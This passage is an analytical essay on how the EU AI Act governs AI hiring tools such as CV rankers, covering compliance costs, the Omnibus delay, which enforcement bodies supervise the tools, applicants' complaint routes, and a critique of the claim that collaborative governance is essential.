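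The applicant ranked 143rd can still seek compensation under equality law or the GDPR, but the bill's withdrawal cost her a way to get evidence. Under the bill, a court might have ordered the retailer or the software firm to disclose the shortlisting rates for men and women, which *Meister* does not entitle her to see. She would still have had to make her claim plausible first, which is difficult for someone who knows only her own score.

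### Vague duties and missing tools

Firms complain that they must prepare for duties whose content nobody has settled. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" remaining risk, and a vendor can spend a lot on lawyers before it learns what either term means for a CV ranker. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause because the common standards did not exist. The member states partly accepted this complaint in their draft of the Omnibus. A recital in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes the compliance burden as "heavier than expected" because standards and national authorities were late.

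*Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025), a review of 41 documents, finds that those who use or distribute AI systems have legal duties without comparable access to the design or training data. A small employer, for example, has to oversee a ranking that even its vendor may be unable to explain.

Some also fear that the AI Act will lead vendors to keep useful hiring tools out of the EU, though there is little public evidence that it has. Losing access to a tool as good as the AI interviewer in the Philippine experiment would be a real loss. But the best-known cases of withheld products concern other laws. In 2024 Meta kept a new model from European customers and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators was mainly about training on personal data.

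### What compliance might cost

The main cost estimates date from 2021 and concern the Commission's proposal, not the final Act.

| Who made the estimate | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, in its proposal | Public money | €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Users pay €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight. |
| The think tank CEPS and two consultancies | The Commission | About €29,000 per system for a firm that starts from nothing. A new quality management system costs €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year. |
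| Center for Data Innovation | Its parent think tank, whose funders include technology companies | €31 billion for the EU economy over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system |

CEPS and the consultancies divided each requirement into tasks, estimated the time each would take and multiplied it by a wage rate. The Commission's own figure is lower partly because the Commission counted human oversight as a cost to users and made a deduction for work that careful firms would do anyway.

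The Center for Data Innovation calculated that €29,000 is about 17% of €170,000 and applied that percentage to AI spending in general. The CEPS researchers objected that the 17% was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Applying that share would cut the €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The €400,000 figure has a better basis, since it is roughly the highest cost of setting up a quality management system plus a year's upkeep, but it applies only to a firm without such a system.

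None of these estimates is specific to hiring. As a rough check, suppose the software firm spent two hours on each of the 488 questions in Punzi and colleagues' checklist. That would take 976 hours and cost about €49,000 at €50 an hour, before any specialist testing. The Commission's figure therefore looks too low for a ranker built on a licensed language model, while the €29,000 estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

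The quality management system is the larger expense, and its cost depends little on how many customers a firm has. At the top of the range, setting up the system and bringing one tool into compliance would cost about €359,000. A vendor with 20 customers would have to recover about €18,000 from each, while one with 2,000 customers would need about €180 from each. The Act's allowances for smaller firms should narrow this gap, but nobody knows by how much.

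Even €18,000 may be affordable for a large employer. If the ranking tool saves a recruiter 25 hours on a vacancy with 400 applicants, it saves about €1,000 at €40 an hour, so the employer recovers the cost after 18 such vacancies. A café that hires two people a year would never recover it.

The burden on small vendors is also bad for applicants. If fixed costs drive those vendors out, more employers will use the same few tools, and the same people will be more likely to be rejected everywhere. This is a better argument for helping small firms than the total cost to the economy. Small vendors should get shared test data, model contracts and clear standards rather than an exemption from bias testing, which is one of the duties most likely to help applicants.

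Supporters of the Act also point out that a common rulebook saves firms money. Without it, the software firm might have to satisfy 27 national laws on the design of hiring tools. Article 114, which labour lawyers dislike as a basis for protecting workers, makes the single set of rules possible. But firms gain little certainty from a common rule that nobody can interpret, so this benefit also depends on the missing standards.

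The audits of language models are the stronger reply, because they found biases too unpredictable for a vendor to rule out without testing. This justifies the cost of testing, but not all the documentation.

### How the two sides fought over the delay

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. On 19 November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table compares some of its proposals with the law that took effect in July 2026.

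| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rules on employment systems | Six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI literacy | No duty on firms; the Commission and member states would encourage training | Firms must take measures to support literacy |
| Registration of exempt systems | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
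| Sensitive data for bias testing | Allowed where necessary | Allowed only where strictly necessary |

The technology lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Google and Uber, welcomed the delay but wanted "bolder" changes, according to Euronews (2025). The union confederation ETUC, in *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025), called on the Commission to withdraw the whole Omnibus and argued that protecting workers' data and rights was not a regulatory burden. Digital rights groups also opposed the Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities accepted some simplification but wanted to keep registration and the AI literacy duty.

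Several governments cared more about knowing the date than about the length of the delay. In their comments of February 2026, Ireland preferred a fixed extension and Denmark supported definitive deadlines. Denmark also wanted guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied, but at least one document, the guidance on monitoring plans, is due only three months before.

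The Parliament, the member states and the Commission were still negotiating at the end of April. On 6 May industriAll Europe, a union federation that represents seven million workers, wrote to Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's negotiators. Its letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), urged her to preserve the protections for workers. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that the provisional deal soon afterwards included the date of 2 December 2027.

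In another win for industry, the legislature took AI safety components in machines, such as a forklift's automatic brake, out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, which sets out the ETUC's position, attributes the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and warns of a gap in protection in the meantime.

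So firms got more time, and the unions and rights groups preserved the registration requirement and a weaker AI literacy duty. The delay was defensible because no harmonised standard was in place by August 2026. But it may affect applicants for much longer than sixteen months, because it also lets more tools qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market. Under the original timetable, a ranking tool first sold in autumn 2026 would have had to comply from the start. The lack of standards was a reason to give such tools more time, but not to exempt them indefinitely.

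### A separate law on algorithmic management

Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute, the ETUC's research centre, called for a dedicated directive on AI in employment in 2021, soon after the Commission proposed the Act. In December 2025 the European Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. It wanted rules for all workers similar to those for platform workers, including a requirement that humans make decisions on matters such as dismissal and pay. The Parliament had to ask because only the Commission can propose such a law.

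The Commission is due to answer this question in its planned Quality Jobs Act. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, wants the act to include a chapter on algorithmic management, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. They want that chapter to require risk assessments before and during use, guarantee independent human review and oblige employers to suspend harmful systems. They also want collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce these systems, since workers who learn about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it.

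*Burnout* (Erne, 2026) recounts that when the Parliament prepared a report on stress and burnout at work, BusinessEurope and other employers' federations wanted it to delete every reference to new EU laws. The Parliament adopted the report anyway, including a call for limits on algorithmic surveillance. Employers are divided over the software itself. In an EU survey from October 2026 that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management, but nearly half distrusted AI for staffing decisions.

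The Commission had still not published the Quality Jobs Act in early December 2026. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, though EFBWW, the builders' union federation, listed demands on subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections, not algorithms. On 7 December, Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that unions wanted the Commission to rework the bill and that publication was expected on 15 December.

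Even a strong proposal would take years to help anyone. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. The deadline for putting it into national law came five years later, and most member states missed it. On the same timetable, the retailer's cashiers would get their new rights at the end of 2031. Applicants would benefit only if the law also covered recruitment.

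## Who supervises and enforces the rules?

Any directive on algorithmic management is years away, so for now applicants and workers depend on the authorities that enforce existing law. The only supervisors that can give orders to the software firm or the retailer under the AI Act are the national market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office. Data protection authorities can also do so, but under the GDPR. The AI Act's other bodies obtain information or give advice.

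| Body | What it can do about a CV ranker | Can it give orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Demand documents and data, test the tool, order corrections or a withdrawal, impose fines | Yes |
| AI Office | Much the same, but only for tools in its remit | Yes |
| Data protection authority | Investigate how the tool uses personal data, restrict that use, impose fines | Yes, under the GDPR |
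| Fundamental-rights bodies, such as equality bodies | Get documents through the market surveillance authority and ask it to test the tool | Not under the AI Act |
| AI Board | Help member states apply the Act consistently | No |
| Advisory Forum | Pass on the views of industry, researchers and civil society | No |
| Scientific Panel | Give technical advice, including to national authorities that ask for it | No |

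### What a national authority can do

Market surveillance authorities check samples of AI products, examine documents such as declarations of conformity, and follow up complaints, according to *Market surveillance*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator.

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74*, these authorities have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This limit hardly matters for the ranker, because an authority could repeat the bias test itself using the firm's 1,000 test CVs and the recruiters' judgments. The code would show little more than how the firm sends CVs to a licensed model.

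The EU's general law on market surveillance also lets inspectors buy products under a false identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do so remotely. An inspector could open an account as an employer, submit the same CV under a German and a Turkish name, and compare the scores. This is probably the easiest useful check on a hiring tool, because inspectors don't need the firm's help.

### How many countries are ready?

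Member states had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had named both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that approves outside assessors. Another 12 had named only one of the two authorities, or had draft laws or announcements, and six had named neither.

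*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), published in September, lists 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries. The list may overstate progress in the EU because it includes three countries outside it and treats regulators in Austria and Belgium as central authorities, although the Future of Life Institute had found that neither country had appointed one. In November, member states were still updating each other on their work to appoint authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

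Sources disagree even about countries that seem ready. The Future of Life Institute includes Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 names its authorities. But a year later, the Danish newspaper article *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints.

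These counts don't show how many staff the authorities have. The Act requires member states to give them adequate money, people and infrastructure, but an authority can exist in law without employing anyone who can test a language model.

The Act reserves supervision of a few areas, such as policing and migration, for data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Employment is not one of them, so each member state chooses who supervises hiring tools. For each of four countries, the Future of Life Institute lists only one market surveillance authority, which presumably covers employment.

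| Member state | Authority |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | Commissioner of Communications |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority |

Italy is the least certain of these because, according to Cabas Arráiz, it spreads its powers over several bodies. The German government's draft law gives the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, but in June the draft still had to pass both chambers of parliament. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities, so an applicant there may have to ask the central contact point which one to approach.

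None of the authorities in the table specialises in employment or discrimination. The general authority would normally supervise a bank's CV ranker too, since financial supervisors cover only systems directly connected with financial services.

### Equality bodies and access to documents

Article 77 gives a telecoms regulator that knows little about discrimination a way to work with an equality body that knows little about software. It covers public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including equality bodies and data protection authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the national authorities, explains that these bodies can request documents produced under the Act and ask a market surveillance authority to test a system.

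Since July 2026, equality bodies have had to request the documents through the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not have the documents, it must get them from the software firm or the retailer without undue delay. The European Parliament and Council also required equality bodies and the authority to help each other, and kept any power equality bodies have under other laws to question companies directly.

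The new route saves firms from answering several authorities about the same tool. But an equality body in a country without a working market surveillance authority has nobody to ask. All 27 member states have named their fundamental-rights bodies. In the Future of Life Institute's table, Belgium, Germany and Spain each list 20, while Hungary lists only its data protection authority. It is unclear whether a Hungarian body that deals with discrimination could use Article 77.

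### Which tools does the AI Office supervise?

The 2024 Act gave the AI Office powers over a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. The Omnibus made these powers exclusive and extended them to cases where the model and the system were developed by different companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the Office sole responsibility for AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines.

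There are exceptions for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Employment is not among them. But the Office supervises an employer only if the employer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. National authorities still supervise all other employers.

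| Who provides the CV ranker? | Who supervises the provider? | Who supervises the retailer? |
|---|---|---|
| The software firm, using a licensed model | National authority | National authority |
| The model's developer, or another company in its group | AI Office | National authority |
| A very large online platform that has the ranker built in | AI Office | National authority |
| The retailer, using a licensed model | National authority | National authority |

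National authorities therefore supervise the software firm's ranker. If the model's developer sold an identical ranker, the AI Office would examine how the developer tested it, and a national authority would examine how the retailer's recruiters used it. If the developer bought the software firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the provider, even though nothing had changed for applicants.

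This division makes sense because the AI Office already supervises general-purpose models and can examine a model and the same company's hiring tool together. If a national authority investigating the software firm cannot get information about the licensed model, it can ask the AI Office for it under Article 75(3). The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

The AI Office can inspect business premises, order companies to explain their systems, make companies' promises binding and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a breach in an area the Office supervises can send it a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

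The Office may not have time for hiring tools. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates AI models had 36 staff. The Office has other staff, but it also has other urgent work. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Office could easily put off examining a tool that ranks applicants lower for career breaks while it deals with an AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers.

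### The bodies that only advise

The European Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members of both serve for two years.

The Panel has 60 independent experts and concentrates on general-purpose models. The European Commission's list of the Panel's areas of expertise includes cyber risks and the measurement of computing power, but not employment. In October the Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. A national authority can ask the Panel for help with a hiring tool, but may have to pay for that help.

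The Advisory Forum is broader. It has five permanent members, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) and three standards bodies, and 174 others selected from more than 700 applications (FRA, 2026). In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL, a non-profit law centre, counts 36 registered non-profits among the 174 and objects that groups focused on rights and the public interest have only a fifth of the seats.

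The Forum elected its two co-chairs on 16 November. One is Laura Lázaro Cabrera, who co-wrote the *AI at Work* brief on gaps in workers' protection, and the other is an executive at a Portuguese AI company. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists AI companions and AI agents as the first topics on which the AI Office may want advice. Hiring is not listed separately, though systems that screen applicants could come up under AI agents.

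The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It can encourage national authorities to treat similar ranking systems alike, but it cannot overrule them. Under rules endorsed in November, its members will elect a chair for a two-year term. Until now, the country holding the EU Council's rotating presidency has chaired the meetings.

### Sandboxes and tests on real applicants

A firm that enters a regulatory sandbox must first agree on a plan with the supervising authority. If the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the AI Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end, the firm receives a report that it can use as evidence of compliance. Because a system that ranks people processes personal data, the data protection authority must also take part.

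The Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than before. A firm that enters on that date will have only four months before the high-risk rules apply. It also has a reason to skip the sandbox, because it could launch the ranker before those rules apply and rely on the exemption for systems already on the market. The AI Office may set up a separate sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

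Under Article 60, firms can also test a ranker on consenting applicants outside a sandbox. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output.

These conditions can suit a CV-ranking tool. The retailer's recruiters could read all 400 CVs as usual while the tool ranked them in the background. Nobody would miss out on a job because of the test, and applicants who refused to take part would not be disadvantaged. The firm would also learn which good candidates its tool ranked too low.

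### A complaint about the ranker

Suppose a ranker first goes on sale in January 2028. That March, when the high-risk rules apply, the retailer uses it to reject the applicant ranked 143rd.

| Stage | What happens | Her formal role under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | She explains to the national authority why she thinks the firm or the retailer broke the Act | Complainant |
| Selection | The authority decides whether to investigate | None |
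| Investigation | The authority collects documents, test data and logs, and may test the tool | None, though it may ask her for information |
| Hearing | The company comments on the measures that the authority plans to take | None |
| Outcome | The authority closes the case, orders changes, or imposes a fine | None |

She can file a complaint without proof. Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, which reproduces the Act's text, shows that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. A union could therefore file a complaint based on many applicants' scores. The authority must take complaints "into account" but need not reply to them.

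The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement, so it is odd that the Act gives people who complain weaker rights than data protection law does. Someone who also complains to the data protection authority can go to court if she hears nothing about her case for three months. The AI Act gives her no similar right against the market surveillance authority, though national law may.

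If the authority does investigate and finds that the ranker breaks the rules, it can give the firm up to 15 working days to correct the ranker or take it off the market. If the firm does neither, the authority can restrict the ranker and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other national authorities must restrict it too. One complaint could therefore get a biased ranker removed from the whole EU. The authority can also require changes to a ranker that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights.

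None of these outcomes reopens her application or pays her anything. An investigation might produce the shortlisting rates for men and women that she would need for a discrimination claim, but the Act gives her no right to see them. An equality body could get them through Article 77, though confidentiality rules may stop it from passing them on.

If the model's developer sold the ranker, she would have to complain about the developer to the AI Office and about the retailer to the national authority, and she may not know who developed the model. During the AI Office's proceedings, the developer has a right to see the file, but she does not. If she sends everything to the national authority, the authority can ask the AI Office to act only if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, which one rejected applicant's score will rarely provide.

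## What does Outeda argue about collaborative governance?

Cancela-Outeda (2024), of the University of Vigo in Spain, regards the AI Office, the AI Board and the national authorities as parts of one emerging system. *The EU's AI Act: A framework for collaborative governance*, an article in the journal *Internet of Things*, argues that collaborative governance inspired this system and is essential to implementing the Act fairly and effectively. Collaborative governance roughly means that public bodies and outside parties deliberate together, in a formal setting, to make or carry out public policy.

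This account relies only on the article's abstract. Cancela-Outeda does not mention employment there, so the applications to hiring tools are not part of the original argument.

The article analyses the Act's text as of April 2024, four months before it entered into force. The AI Office was the only EU-level body covered in the article that existed at the time. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum more than two years later, and some member states still lack authorities. Cancela-Outeda was therefore judging a design and could not have known how well the bodies would work together. The article also predates the Digital Omnibus, which gave the AI Office more power.

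### The argument step by step

The abstract gives the main claims without the reasoning that connects them. One way to complete the argument is as follows.

1. The Act provides for the AI Office, the AI Board, an advisory forum, a scientific panel and national authorities, so that the law works throughout the EU. *(Stated)*
2. Together these bodies are becoming a single European governance system, inspired by collaborative governance. *(Stated)*
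3. None of them has enough knowledge and legal power to implement the Act alone. *(Supplied)*
4. Bodies that depend on one another implement a law more fairly and effectively if they deliberate together. *(Supplied)*
5. No other arrangement would work well enough. *(Supplied)*
6. Collaborative governance is therefore essential to fair and effective implementation. *(Stated, but not as a conclusion from the other steps)*

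Cancela-Outeda adds that the system has strengths and potential areas for improvement, but the abstract does not name any.

The claim that no single body can manage alone is plausible. If the software firm's ranker marks down women with career breaks, a national authority can examine it, the AI Office may hold information about the licensed model, and an equality body knows discrimination law.

It is much harder to show that no other arrangement would work. The EU could have created one central agency with its own inspectors, lawyers and software engineers. The Omnibus took a small step in that direction by giving the AI Office exclusive powers over some systems, so the legislature evidently did not consider shared supervision essential for those.

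The abstract's central sentence is also ambiguous. Cancela-Outeda describes a system "inspired by collaborative governance, which is essential" to fair and effective implementation. "Which" could refer to collaborative governance or to the whole system. If it refers to the system, the claim is modest, since hardly anyone would deny that a common law needs some common system to apply it. The legislature made much the same point in *Recital 148* of the AI Act, which calls for a framework to coordinate the work and build expertise at EU level. Novelli, Floridi and their co-authors, who analysed how the same bodies would enforce the Act, also stress coordination. The article's title suggests that Cancela-Outeda means the stronger claim, that collaborative governance itself is essential, and this is the claim worth testing.

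"Fair" could also mean either that a system that ranks job applicants gets the same scrutiny in Lyon as in Vienna, or that the applicants themselves are treated fairly. The AI Board could achieve much of that consistency in scrutiny without consulting any applicants.

### Six conditions

Whether the Act creates collaborative governance depends on the definition. Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), give the best-known one, which has six conditions:

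1. Public agencies or institutions set up the forum.
2. Its participants include people or groups from outside government.
3. Participants take a direct part in decisions, and the agencies do not merely consult them.
4. The forum has a formal organisation and meets as a group.
5. It aims for consensus, even if it does not always reach it.
6. It deals with public policy or public management.

Ansell and Gash kept the definition narrow so that they could compare similar cases. A 1998 American law created one arrangement that meets it. The law required states and localities that received federal money for job training to convene boards of public and private members, which developed and oversaw policy on training and unemployment. Bargaining between government, unions and employers' associations also meets the definition.

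The third condition, that outsiders must help reach the decision, excludes the most arrangements. The agency may still have the final say. Surveys and focus groups do not qualify because participants cannot deliberate with the agency or with one another. An advisory committee qualifies only if its advice is closely linked to what the agency decides, and Ansell and Gash note that such committees are often far removed from real decisions.

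They contrast collaborative governance with two other ways of making policy. In *adversarial* policymaking, interest groups fight and the winner takes all. In *managerial* policymaking, an agency decides by itself, usually with the help of its own experts. An agency that consults widely and then decides alone is still managerial by this definition. So giving industry, unions and researchers somewhere to express their views does not by itself make governance under the Act collaborative.

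### The model behind the definition

Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases to find out when collaboration succeeds. They had planned to code the cases and analyse them statistically, but the original researchers used different terms for similar things and often left out information. So Ansell and Gash built a model from some of the cases, tested it on others and revised it, over four rounds.

The model begins with three *starting conditions*: how unequal the parties are in power and resources, what they stand to gain by taking part, and whether they have a history of conflict. Inequality can ruin the process. When the government of Ontario tried to make policy on job training and workplace safety collaboratively, firms used their informal access to senior officials to get around it. People have less reason to take part if they think their advice is a formality, or if they can get what they want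 from a court or legislature.

*Leadership* and *institutional design* affect how the process goes. A good leader keeps the parties involved and helps weaker ones be heard. Good institutional design includes everyone the issue affects, sets clear ground rules and makes the proceedings transparent.

Collaboration is a cycle. Face-to-face dialogue builds trust, trust makes people more committed to the process, and committed people are more likely to agree on what the problem is. That agreement makes "small wins" possible, which build more trust. Suppose vendors, unions and equality bodies met to discuss how to test CV rankers for bias. They might agree on a shared set of test CVs long before they agreed on an acceptable ratio between women's and men's shortlisting rates. Producing the CVs together might then make the ratio easier to discuss.

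The model gives only limited support to the claim that collaboration is essential. American cases and disputes over natural resources are overrepresented among the 137 cases, and very few of the studies measured whether the resulting policies worked. Most looked at whether the participants negotiated in good faith, reached agreement or were satisfied. Ansell and Gash therefore could not tell whether collaborative governance is more effective than adversarial or managerial governance. In their encyclopedia article *Collaborative Governance*, Voets, Brandsen and colleagues (2021) consider this criticism still valid.

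Voets and colleagues also think that hierarchy is likely to work better where a problem calls for authority. Ordering a biased ranker off the market surely requires authority, because a regulator that first needed the vendor's agreement would be weak. Collaboration seems more useful earlier, when someone has to decide what counts as bias and how to test for it.

They are less fair in saying that the leading models do not account for likely inequalities of power and information, since Ansell and Gash make unequal power the first of their starting conditions. In a later study of who gets included in collaborations, Ansell and colleagues (2020) found that actively managing inclusion was centrally important. An open invitation is not enough, because someone has to seek out the people who would not otherwise turn up.

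### A wider definition

Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh (2012), in *An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance*, use the term much more broadly. Their definition covers ways of making and managing public policy that engage people constructively across the boundaries between agencies, between levels of government, or between the public, private and civic spheres. The collaboration must serve a public purpose "that could not otherwise be accomplished". It can be informal and need not include anyone outside government, so a river commission made up only of state and federal officials would count.

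Emerson and colleagues describe three elements that reinforce one another: people engage with each other on principled terms, develop trust and a shared commitment, and acquire the rules, knowledge and resources to act together. They call the result a "collaborative governance regime" when collaboration becomes the prevailing pattern of behaviour. A statute that creates the bodies and the rules can't also create this behaviour.

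The choice of definition affects which real cases count as collaborative governance. *Drivers and Dynamics of Collaborative Governance in Environmental Management* (Ulibarri, Imperial and colleagues, 2023) discusses American partnerships that protect river estuaries. These partnerships met the narrow definition while planning, but some of the structures that later carried out the plans did not clearly meet it. Ulibarri and colleagues prefer the wider definition because it lets researchers learn from more kinds of cooperation. They also cite research on flood management in Vietnam that found "captured collaboration", in which several bodies depended on one another but the central state dominated.

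Cancela-Outeda may well mean the term in its wider sense, though the abstract does not define it. Batory and Svensson (2019), in *The fuzzy concept of collaborative governance*, reviewed 704 article abstracts and examined 40 articles more closely. They found that American scholars tend to emphasise outside parties, whereas European public administration scholars often include coordination among public bodies. They also warn that the loosest versions amount to "little more than a general sense that multiple actors come together".

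The wider definition creates a problem for the argument, however. If an arrangement counts as collaborative governance only when its purpose "could not otherwise be accomplished", then collaborative governance is essential by definition. Before using the label, someone who relies on this definition has to show that the Act's purposes cannot be achieved without collaboration, which is the same unproved step as before.

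### The Act's bodies against the narrow definition

The six conditions apply to the three bodies where people from different organisations meet, but not to the AI Office or the national authorities, which are agencies.

| Condition | AI Board | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up by public institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes outsiders | No | Yes | Yes, as independent experts |
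| Members take a direct part in decisions | Partly | No, unless its advice proves decisive | No, unless its advice proves decisive |
| Formal, and meets as a group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must aim for consensus | Not under the Act | Not under the Act | Not under the Act |
| Deals with public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Board fails because it has no outside members. Under the 2024 text of Article 65, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, the Board consists of member states' representatives, with the European Data Protection Supervisor as an observer and the AI Office attending without a vote. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) list the participants on 24 March 2025 as 26 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the Supervisor and EU officials, with no company, union or campaign group.

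The European Commission calls the Board "a key advisory body", so it does not decide cases either. But its advice can influence decisions fairly directly, because the governments it advises also send its members, and their authorities enforce the Act. If the Board recommended a way of testing CV rankers, for example, its members could press their own authorities to use it.

The Advisory Forum has the opposite weakness. It has plenty of outside members, but neither the Commission nor the Board has to follow their advice. Whether the Forum meets the third condition depends on how they use that advice, and the Forum has met only twice, so it is too early to tell. A simple test would be to compare its opinions with the guidelines the Commission later adopts. If the Commission regularly changed its drafts in response, or explained why it had not, the Forum would come close to the narrow definition.

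The Scientific Panel is further from collaborative governance. Its members are chosen for their expertise and do not represent anyone the Act affects. Ansell and Gash use the term "managerial" for an agency that makes decisions with the help of experts. Calling the Panel managerial is not a criticism, because an authority that needs to understand a language model should consult experts on language models.

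None of the three bodies clearly meets all six conditions, and the legislature did not promise that they would. Recital 148 refers to integrating stakeholders and describes the Forum's task as contributing their "input", but it does not mention sharing decisions with them.

### Where the label fits

The wider definition suits the Act better, especially the way the Commission and the member states share the work. The AI Office has to share information with national authorities. Equality bodies and market surveillance authorities have to help each other, and a restriction in one country can extend to all. These arrangements cross the boundaries between agencies and between levels of government, as Emerson and colleagues require.

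Much of this cooperation, though, consists of legal duties with deadlines, which officials can carry out without real commitment. An authority could send the AI Office a request, get a reply on the thirtieth day and learn nothing useful. Ansell and Gash stress that even mandatory collaboration needs the participants' support. The shared system exists in law, but nobody can yet show that collaboration is the norm within it, least of all for hiring tools, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

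The largest recent decision about those rules, the sixteen-month delay, was made outside the Act's collaborative bodies. Companies and unions lobbied the EU institutions, which was closer to adversarial policymaking. This doesn't refute Cancela-Outeda's claim, which is about implementing the law rather than amending it. But it shows that interest groups can seek influence outside those bodies, which Ansell and Gash regard as a threat to collaboration unless the parties know they need each other.

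### Where outsiders come closest to deciding

The drafting of harmonised standards at CEN and CENELEC comes closest to the narrow definition, though Cancela-Outeda's abstract does not list it. Their committees are formal, meet as groups and aim for consensus, and companies and other outsiders take part. The Commission still decides whether to cite a finished standard, but the definition allows a public agency to keep the final say.

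The first condition is the one the standards bodies may not meet, because they are private associations that existed long before the Act. Even so, the people who draft a standard on bias have far more influence than the Advisory Forum's members over how the software firm tests its ranker. Unions have no vote in the standards bodies.

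## Would collaboration make the rules work for hiring tools?

Unions have no vote on standards, but that would matter less if people who know about work could influence the rules elsewhere. Vendors, employers, officials and worker representatives also meet in the Advisory Forum, in regulatory sandboxes and in negotiations at individual firms. If Cancela-Outeda's claim that collaboration is essential also holds for employment, collaboration should be improving the rules for hiring tools in at least some of these settings.

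| Setting | Who takes part | Who can block a result | What has come of it by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards at CEN and CENELEC | Experts, mostly from companies and consultancies | National standards bodies by voting, and the Commission by refusing to cite a standard | One cited standard, on quality management |
| Advisory Forum | 174 selected members and five permanent ones | Nobody, because it only gives advice | Two meetings |
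| Sandboxes | A firm and the authorities that supervise it | The authority can stop a test, and the firm can leave | Guidance for firms, but little evidence about applicants |
| Workplace negotiation | The employer and a works council or union | A German works council can block monitoring technology; elsewhere the employer can often go ahead | Agreements at some firms |

### What each side knows

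The best argument for collaboration is that no one involved knows enough on their own. A telecoms regulator may never have tested a language model. The software firm has, but it may not know that the retailer's managers treat anyone who refuses a Sunday shift as unreliable. A cashier knows this, and that many of the people who refuse are single parents. The applicant ranked 143rd knows that the gap in her CV was for childcare. The firm could test its ranker in good faith and still miss these facts.

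Some evidence suggests that pooling this knowledge helps. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes "policy prototyping", in which people try to turn an abstract legal rule into a working procedure. More than fifty companies did this through Open Loop, a programme run by Meta, and found some requirements on risk management, transparency and human oversight unclear or impractical. In another exercise, companies, civil society groups and technical experts drafted documents to show compliance with the human oversight rules. They found the vague wording a problem, but some also liked the room it left for different points of view.

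An exercise like Open Loop's is good for finding rules that are hard to follow, but it is less likely to reveal rules that are too weak, because companies have little reason to look for those. So who takes part matters as much as whether there is any collaboration.

### Who writes the standards

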